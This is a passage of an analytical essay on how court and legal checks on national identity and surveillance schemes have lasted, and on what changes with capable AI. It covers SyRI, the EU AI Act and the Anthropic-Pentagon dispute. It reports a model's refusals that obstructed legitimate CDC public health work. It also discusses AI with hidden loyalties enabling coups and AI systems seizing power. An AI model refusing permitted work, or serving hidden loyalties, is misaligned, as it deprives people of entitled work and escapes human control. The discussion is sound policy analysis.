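A precise prohibition has held up better than a precise procedure. The six-month limit on UIDAI's logs leaves little to interpret and has lasted eight years. The ruling on private companies was vaguer. By February 2019, Desouza (2019) was already suggesting that data protection laws could help restore companies' access to Aadhaar, though the Supreme Court might then want to examine the change. The government issued its decree the next month, more than four years before Parliament passed a data protection law.

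### Deletion and storage limits outlast limits on use

France is a direct counterexample to this. The central file came back, and the limit on using a fingerprint to look up a name, which survives, is a limit on use. Some of India's limits on use have also held, since nobody has to link a phone or a bank account to Aadhaar.

Other checks have held. The EU kept its 90-day erasure rule in a rewrite that loosened the limits on use, and Britain has not rebuilt its register.

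But the deletions are weak evidence, because the governments in Britain and Mauritius had already come out against their databases. No court in these disputes made an unwilling government erase a national register. The nearest example is the French order to destroy surplus passport fingerprints, and it is unclear whether officials obeyed it. Deletion may look durable mainly because governments agree to it when they no longer want the data.

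### A check works only while other institutions support it

Mexico is the clearest example of a check that gave way, because the data protection authority that helped defeat the phone register no longer existed when the biometric CURP was introduced.

India never had an independent regulator for Aadhaar. The Carnegie Endowment (2017) pointed out that UIDAI both held the data and regulated access to it, and received fees for letting private bodies carry out identity checks. The agency therefore had a financial reason to allow more of the private use it was responsible for restraining.

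*The Comparative Constitutional Compliance Database*, which covers 175 countries from 1900 to 2020, finds that governments comply with their constitutions more in democracies, and also where the constitution allows for the dismissal of a head of state or government who breaks it. These are correlations, and countries that adopt dismissal clauses may differ in other ways.

Democracies also fail to comply with court rulings. The *Non-Implementation Reports* from re:constitution, which cover 382 rulings of the EU's Court of Justice and 650 of the European Court of Human Rights, describe some member states leaving judgments unimplemented for years. Sometimes the only cause is slow legislation. Stiansen (2019) describes legislative compliance with the human rights court's judgments as "delayed but not derailed". The worse cases are Hungary and Poland, where Hernández (2024) describes a deliberate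 strategy of ignoring EU rulings and disputing the EU court's final authority.

Public anger may not make up for weak institutions. According to PoliSciData's *Public Outrage Over Judicial Noncompliance Depends on Expectations*, a summary of research on Colombian court orders, people's reactions depend on how much they expected officials to disobey, so citizens who are used to officials ignoring judges may hardly react.

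Governments rarely defied a final ruling openly in the identity disputes. India and France both complied, then later restored much of the power they had lost by other means. A researcher who checked only the initial response would probably count both as compliance, so compliance rates are likely to overstate how long a limit lasts.

The reasoning also risks being circular, because whenever a check fails, one can find some institution that did not help. This objection does not apply to Mexico, because Congress had weakened the other institutions before it passed the CURP reform. But Mexico also provides a counterexample, since its new telecommunications regulator tells phone companies not to ask for biometrics even though the authority that fought for that limit no longer exists.

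### Whether losing in court strengthens a scheme

Opponents who sue over a scheme and lose most of the case may leave it stronger. Tarangini Sriraman, who has written a history of Indian identity documents, made this argument in The Wire, an Indian news site, after the Aadhaar judgment. In Sriraman's view, the ruling gave "powerful legitimacy" to UIDAI and the government because the majority declared that Aadhaar empowers marginalised people and enlarges their dignity. A spokesman for the governing party called the judgment a vindication. Even Kapil Sibal, a lawyer for one of the petitioners, praised the limit on private companies and said he understood using Aadhaar to pay benefits.

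Later litigation gives this some support. In June 2026 India's Supreme Court asked the government to respond to a petition to make officials accept Aadhaar only as proof of identity, and not of citizenship, address or date of birth (The Pioneer's *SC seeks Centre, States’ response on Aadhaar as identity proof* (2026)). The petitioner disputes what the card proves but does not challenge the scheme itself.

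A court challenge that partly fails can still remove the worst powers. Human Rights Watch (2018) regretted that India's Supreme Court had upheld Aadhaar but called its limits on compulsory use important. Campaigners describe the same judgments in opposite ways, and both descriptions are accurate. Privacy International's *A Guide to Litigating Identity Systems* counts the Indian and Kenyan rulings among those that upheld the systems, while OpenGlobalRights' *Human rights gateway or gatekeeper* lists them among decisions that limited or nullified them.

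Agathis credits the Kenyan lawsuits with sparing people a more intrusive system and writes that Maisha Namba is optional and does not store biometrics in its database. But the same article calls Maisha Namba the only identity card, so the claim that it is optional is hard to accept.

The reply seems stronger in India. Aadhaar had enrolled 1.2 billion people and had a determined government behind it, so it would probably have survived without the court's praise. But the rules on bank accounts and phones that the court struck down were a real burden, and they have not returned. The 2020 ruling in Kenya is a better example of legitimation. The judges removed only powers the government did not plan to use, and accepted that the rest of the biometric data was necessary. Formici (2022) observes in *Digital Welfare State and Fundamental Rights* that neither the Kenyan nor the Jamaican court rejected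 biometric identification in principle.

### Few cases, and an unrepresentative sample

People sue where they think a judge might rule against the government and the government might obey. *Towards the Evaluation of Socio-Digital ID Ecosystems in Africa* (van der Spuy, Bhandari and colleagues, 2022) covers identity systems in ten countries, including Rwanda, Tanzania and Zimbabwe. Of the ten, only Kenya appears in the table, although Ugandan groups also sued in 2022. Countries where a challenge would be hopeless or dangerous are largely missing, so the cases probably make checks look more effective than they are in most of the world. The cases also leave out some checks that worked, because when a minister drops a fingerprint database on legal advice, there is no judgment to study.

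Participants in the lawsuits also wrote much of the comparative literature. *Contesting the Foundations of Digital Public Infrastructure* (Cioffi, Adelmant and colleagues, 2023) draws lessons from Uganda, Mexico, Kenya and Serbia, and some of its authors were involved in the litigation. They know things outsiders don't, but they are hardly neutral about the harms.

Fourteen disputes are too few to separate four overlapping explanations. Jamaica's ruling came early, applied a strict test and had an opposition party behind it, and any of these could explain why it lasted. Older cases might help, such as two that Formici mentions, in which courts in the Philippines in 1998 and Taiwan in 2005 rejected planned identity schemes, mainly over privacy. Whether those limits lasted depends on what the two governments did over the following decades.

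Changes of government make it even harder to isolate the effect of a ruling. President Uhuru Kenyatta's government kept pursuing its scheme after Ngaah stopped the Huduma card in October 2021. Formici describes a bill from that year that would have kept the scheme compulsory and penalised parents who failed to register a baby within 90 days. It had not passed when William Ruto won the 2022 election. Biometric Update reports that Ruto's government closed the scheme at least partly because its predecessor had failed to engage with Kenyans. The court delayed Huduma Namba, but the election seems to have ended it. Agathis gives the judges too much credit in calling the 2020 judgment "the nail in the coffin".

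Elections also help explain the outcomes in Britain and Mauritius. In France a change of government did not protect the limit, and the second file appeared under the party whose senators had challenged the first. Jamaica is the clearest evidence that a ruling can work by itself, because Andrew Holness's government lost the case in 2019, stayed in office and still made enrolment voluntary.

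## What changes when surveillance uses more capable AI

Identity schemes were usually visible to the people who opposed them. The government passed a law or at least announced a programme, asked everyone to enrol, handed out cards and employed thousands of staff. Each step gave somebody a chance to object. A government that uses AI to analyse the records, photographs and messages it already holds can skip some of these steps, though probably not all.

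### The law and the enrolment drive

Julian Robinson could challenge Jamaica's identity Act clause by clause because Parliament had published it. An agency that buys software to analyse its existing records often needs no new Act. In January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to require "any lawful use" in its AI contracts, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). That leaves existing law as the only limit on how the department uses the AI. Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, objected that AI permits kinds of surveillance that "existing law was not written to address". For example, American agencies have bought phone location records from commercial brokers without a warrant. A shortage of analysts used to limit what the agencies could learn from those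 records.

The lack of a statute helps governments less in Europe, where it can be a reason to rule against them. Ireland's regulator objected to the welfare department's face matching because no law clearly authorised it.

While a government is enrolling people in a biometric scheme, they can refuse to take part and lawyers have time to sue. Hungarians could not boycott the face searches that parliament allowed in March 2025, because they had provided their photographs years earlier to get driving licences. The United States also combined citizenship records without requiring people to enrol.

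AI may also weaken the protection that comes from keeping databases separate. India's Supreme Court was reassured by the separate silos around Aadhaar. But an official with access to several databases could have an AI system query each one and combine the results into a report on a person. Nobody would have merged the databases, so a rule against merging them might not apply. AI could also match J. Smith in one British department's records to John H. Smith in another's. Statistical programs have matched such records for decades, so AI would mainly make matching cheaper and reduce the preparation it needs. How far governments will use AI in this way is not yet known.

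### Surveillance without a card

Someone who loses a pension for lack of an identity card knows about it and can show a judge the letter, but people usually don't know when a computer has read their messages.

Until recently, the cost of labour protected most people from close surveillance. A city with 10,000 cameras records 240,000 hours of video a day, and watching all of it once would take 30,000 people working eight-hour shifts. Most footage therefore went unwatched until police had a crime to investigate. AI models that can interpret video and text make it possible to search everything collected for a particular act or statement, such as a person putting up a poster or a message that mocks a minister. The American civil liberties groups ACLU and CDT (2026) warned a court about the dangers of applying AI to the large amounts of data that the defence department and other agencies collect.

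American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and by January 2026 their contract terms allowed them to analyse foreign intelligence with it. Routine analysis of the whole US population is a forecast, but the software can already do most of what this would require.

Secret surveillance is much older than AI, and judges have found ways to deal with missing proof. The European Court of Human Rights inferred that Moscow's police had used face recognition from the speed of an arrest. But a court can make that inference only after an arrest, and for most people whom software scans but does not flag, nothing will ever happen from which a court could infer surveillance.

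### How SyRI worked

A Dutch court faced several of these problems in 2020, before today's language models existed, in a case about SyRI. The system, whose name is short for the Dutch for "system risk indication", linked government records to look for fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. It did not involve cards or enrolment. It had a statutory basis from January 2014, but officials had already used SyRI or its forerunners in 22 projects since 2008.

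The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) describes how SyRI projects worked. A city and agencies such as the tax office asked the minister to run a project, usually on one poor neighbourhood, and then supplied records from up to 17 categories, including debts, housing, pensions and education. The judges found it hard to think of any personal data that the list left out.

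A separate agency replaced names, addresses and citizen numbers with codes and ran the records through a risk model. The model gave points for suspicious facts, with more points for rarer ones. For example, a man who claimed welfare as a single person but also received a health care allowance for married couples might score 60 points when the threshold was 50. The agency would then look up his name in a key file and send his records to analysts at the labour inspectorate. If they thought he was worth investigating, a "risk report" on him stayed in a register for two years, and nobody had to tell him. The codes therefore hid the names only of people who scored below the threshold.

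### A risk model the judges could not inspect

Privacy groups and others sued over SyRI in March 2018, and a trade union federation joined them. They called it a dragnet that used deep learning. The government replied that the system merely compared facts using "a simple decision tree". The judges could not tell who was right, because the government would not disclose the model or the facts that earned points, arguing that people would change their behaviour to avoid detection. That is a real concern, since one of the few examples it published was a person with several lock-up garages, and a fraudster who knew this could rent them in a cousin's name.

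The court accepted that fighting fraud justified such a system, and did not require the government to prove beforehand that SyRI worked. It also assumed, in the government's favour, that SyRI did not yet use deep learning. The government still lost, because the judges did not know which factors earned points or how officials had validated the model, and so could not conclude that the intrusion was proportionate. They were also concerned that the model might pick people out because they were poor or had an immigrant background, and that no independent body reviewed a project before it began.

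Secrecy usually protects surveillance from challenge, but it was the reason the Dutch government lost this case. The same reasoning could apply to far more complicated AI, because a judge doesn't need to understand how a system works to ask whether anyone independent has checked it. Disclosure may achieve less with newer systems, since the Dutch judges could have learned a good deal from a list of suspicious facts but would learn almost nothing from the billions of numbers inside a neural network. The court left room for other safeguards to make up for a lack of insight, and independent tests for error and bias would be an obvious choice.

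### Profiling after the judgment

The court struck out SyRI's legal basis but kept the section that lets agencies share data to fight fraud. It declined to order the release of the risk models because the claimants could seek that through a different procedure. It also refused to order the data destroyed, calling the request too general. The government did not appeal, and IAPP's *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* describes the ruling's immediate effects as limited.

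Reporters later found much the same profiling under another name. Lighthouse Reports' *The Algorithm Addiction* describes how documents from the city of Utrecht led to dozens of poor neighbourhoods where agencies were still combining records. One risk indicator was being a single mother who had a baby while on welfare. Lighthouse Reports' *Automating Distrust* reports that, after months of further reporting, the government announced it would stop all its neighbourhood projects against benefit fraud. A freedom of information request and the journalists' work seem to have ended a practice that had survived the judgment.

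An Act in force since 1 March 2025 has given data sharing a new legal basis. It covers four existing partnerships that deal with matters such as organised crime and money laundering. The Government of the Netherlands' *Entry into effect of the Data Processing by Partnerships Act* (2024) describes the Act as a set of strict conditions and safeguards. The coalition that defeated SyRI in court calls it "Super SyRI" because it lets authorities and companies pool their data (Privacy First's *Civil rights coalition*). The nickname is somewhat unfair, since the law is mostly aimed at more serious crime than benefit fraud. But some Dutch agencies now have more explicit powers to link records than they had before the SyRI ruling.

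### Officials who could refuse or leak

Dutch insiders had been warning about the neighbourhood projects for more than a decade. One data protection officer wrote, "We will find fraud here because we have looked," in a comment that eventually reached reporters. If software replaces most of the people who run such a project, fewer insiders will be able to write such warnings or pass them on.

In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) make a much broader version of this argument. Even dictators depend on soldiers to use force and civil servants to carry out decisions, and these people can refuse, delay or leak. Davidson and his colleagues argue that if AI could do the work of soldiers and officials, and obeyed whoever controlled it, a small group could seize or hold power without their cooperation. They worry particularly about AI with hidden loyalties and about leaders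 who keep the most powerful systems to themselves. Their forecast concerns future AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as strategy and cyberattack, a higher level of capability than surveillance requires.

Even when a computer can identify protesters, the state still needs police to arrest them. Budapest's police had cameras at the 2025 Pride march but could hardly have fined everyone there. This need for officers is a serious obstacle to a coup carried out by software, at least until robots can do police work. The obstacle is weaker in a country where food, pay and travel all depend on one digital identity, because an official could punish someone without an arrest by suspending their identity number.

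The need for human cooperation has also been a weaker safeguard than the argument suggests. East Germany's secret police employed about 90,000 people in 1989, in a country of about 16 million, and most of them followed orders. But a force that large was expensive and left extensive paper records.

AI might also refuse government requests. In 2025, a commercial version of Claude turned down some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California. But the refusals obstructed legitimate public health work, and Anthropic and its partners helped the agency remove them. A ruler who controlled a model's training could presumably also remove refusals that protected citizens.

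Finally, a ruler who replaces people with AI has to trust the AI. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* at the online forum LessWrong argued that attempting such a coup would make it easier for AI systems with aims of their own to take power, because few humans would be left to control them. This risk might deter a cautious plotter, but it offers little reassurance to everyone else.

The argument is more convincing about surveillance than about coups. Current AI can largely do the office tasks of sorting messages, matching records and drawing up lists of suspects. Surveillance programmes once needed many people for this work, and those people were potential witnesses.

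### Courts that judge last year's software

The SyRI case took 22 months from summons to judgment. India took years to enrol its population in Aadhaar, which gave its Supreme Court some chance to act before everyone depended on the system. A system that runs on existing records can be ready within weeks, as the new American citizenship search was.

The software may also change while judges are considering it. Anthropic sued the US government in March 2026 over its treatment of the company and announced a new model, Mythos, in April. According to news reports cited by the California court, the National Security Agency and NASA were deploying Mythos around that time, months before any final ruling. If agencies keep replacing models this quickly, a judgment about how one model behaves will often be out of date by the time the court issues it.

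Judges can partly avoid this problem by ruling on what the law allows, whatever software is in use. The Dutch court did so when it took into account that SyRI's statute left room for deep learning. The government would have found it harder to avoid that ruling by updating the software.

### What governments still need

A government that uses more capable AI still needs data, money, computers and someone to supply the model. Lawmakers and judges can control each of these.

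Limiting what data the state can access is the most promising way to check AI surveillance, because even more capable software cannot search records it cannot reach. If an office has erased its copy of someone's fingerprints, better AI cannot recover it. The Dutch agencies needed legal authority to pool their files, so the court might have stopped the later projects if it had also struck down that authority.

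Control over spending is a weaker check on AI surveillance than it was on identity schemes. Britain's official forecaster put the cost of digital ID at £1.8 billion over three years. Anthropic's 2025 agreement to bring AI into use across the US defence department was worth at most $200 million over two years, and a parliament is more likely to overlook the smaller sum. Limiting access to computing power is also a weak check, because running a trained model takes far less of it than training one, and an agency can rent what it needs.

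AI could also help the people who check governments. Limits on how a database may be used, such as those on Aadhaar and the French TES file, need constant monitoring. Software could read every entry in a search log and flag an official who repeatedly looks up journalists. The government version of Claude already records a risk score for each request. Anthropic cannot see the scores, but an inspector with a legal right to them could.

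Auditors can test a model in ways they cannot test a person. For example, they could give it 10,000 invented benefit claims that differ only in the claimant's neighbourhood and count how often it flags claims from each one. Litigants could use AI to search thousands of pages of released documents, which small campaign groups can rarely afford to pay people to do.

These expectations are reasonable, but they all depend on access to information about the system. The SyRI claimants had good lawyers and expert support but could not see the model itself. AI will help challengers most where the law already entitles them to logs and documents, and least where surveillance is secret.

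### The European Union's AI Act

The EU has tried to regulate the technology directly. Since 2 February 2025, its AI Act has banned police from using live biometric identification, such as face recognition cameras, in public places, with three exceptions. Police may use it to search for missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction or trafficking, to respond to an imminent threat to life or a threatened terrorist attack, and to look for suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

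A country that wants to use these exceptions must first pass its own law, which gives opponents a statute to challenge. A judge or an independent authority must also approve each use, though in an emergency police can begin first and request approval within 24 hours. London's routine deployments, which the High Court upheld in April 2026, would be hard to reconcile with these limits, but the Act does not apply in Britain because it has left the EU.

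The EU AI Act restricts biometric searches of recorded images much less than live identification. It classes these later searches as "high-risk" and normally requires approval for them, but those rules will apply only from 2 December 2027, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*. The original date was August 2026. Identification after a short delay still counts as live, so police cannot avoid the ban by waiting a few minutes. But the ban probably doesn't cover an officer who runs a photograph of a demonstration through a database the next week.

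The Act also bans building face recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or security cameras. The ban does not cover photographs that people gave the state for passports and identity cards, which are usually of better quality. Systems used only for national security are exempt from the Act. SyRI might also have fallen outside the Act if it was as simple as the government claimed, because the Act's definition of AI excludes programs that only follow rules written by people.

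These gaps largely match the ways AI surveillance differs from an identity scheme. The Act controls the use of a visible camera van much better than a search of old records in an office. It may still prove useful, since the bans have been in force for less than two years, but the European Commission's inaction over Hungary was not a promising start.

### A supplier refuses

The most prominent refusal by an AI supplier came from Anthropic. Its contract let the US defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, use Claude for much of its work, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two.

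Anthropic argued that the law had fallen behind what AI can do with data about Americans, and that its AI model, Claude, might collect more about them than its user intended. It also considered Claude too unreliable for autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier.

The department mainly argued that elected leaders and the law, not a company, should decide how the armed forces use a tool. Its under secretary, Emil Michael, said Anthropic's leaders had told him that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reported that Todd Blanche of the Justice Department wrote that operational control belongs to the president and Michael's department, "not a tech company". Thayer (2026),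 in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, added that a company is free to criticise the government or decline its business, but creates uncertainty if it supplies an essential system and reserves control over lawful uses.

On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He threatened either to label it a risk to the military supply chain or to invoke a law that could compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. On 27 February, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. A little over an hour later, Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The department then formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, so the company had to sue in two courts.

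In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The government had warned of sabotage, but the evidence showed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the department had it. Lin also stressed that the department was free to choose another supplier.

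The appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September, two to one, under the other law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Hegseth had raised a "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models failing during operations, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority thought the designation reasonable and rejected the retaliation claim. Together, the two rulings let the department exclude Anthropic from military contracts but not extend the ban to the whole government or to contractors' other business.

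On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). It argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicts that the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed three major rulings in the executive's favor since 2018.

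The refusal was a weak check on surveillance. The limit existed only in a contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not see what the department asked Claude to do. Hegseth told the company that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. The lawsuits concern how the government may treat a company that refuses, so even a complete victory for Anthropic would not settle what the department may do to Americans with another company's model.

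Anthropic's refusal turned a confidential negotiation into a public argument about domestic surveillance, and employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. People who build AI can still object, even if fewer officials are needed to use it. But the severity of the response may make other companies less willing to refuse.

The department has a good argument that a private company should not decide how far a state may watch its citizens. Voters did not choose Anthropic, and the company could change its policy at any time. This is a reason for Congress to set the limit by statute, which would bind the department whichever supplier it used.
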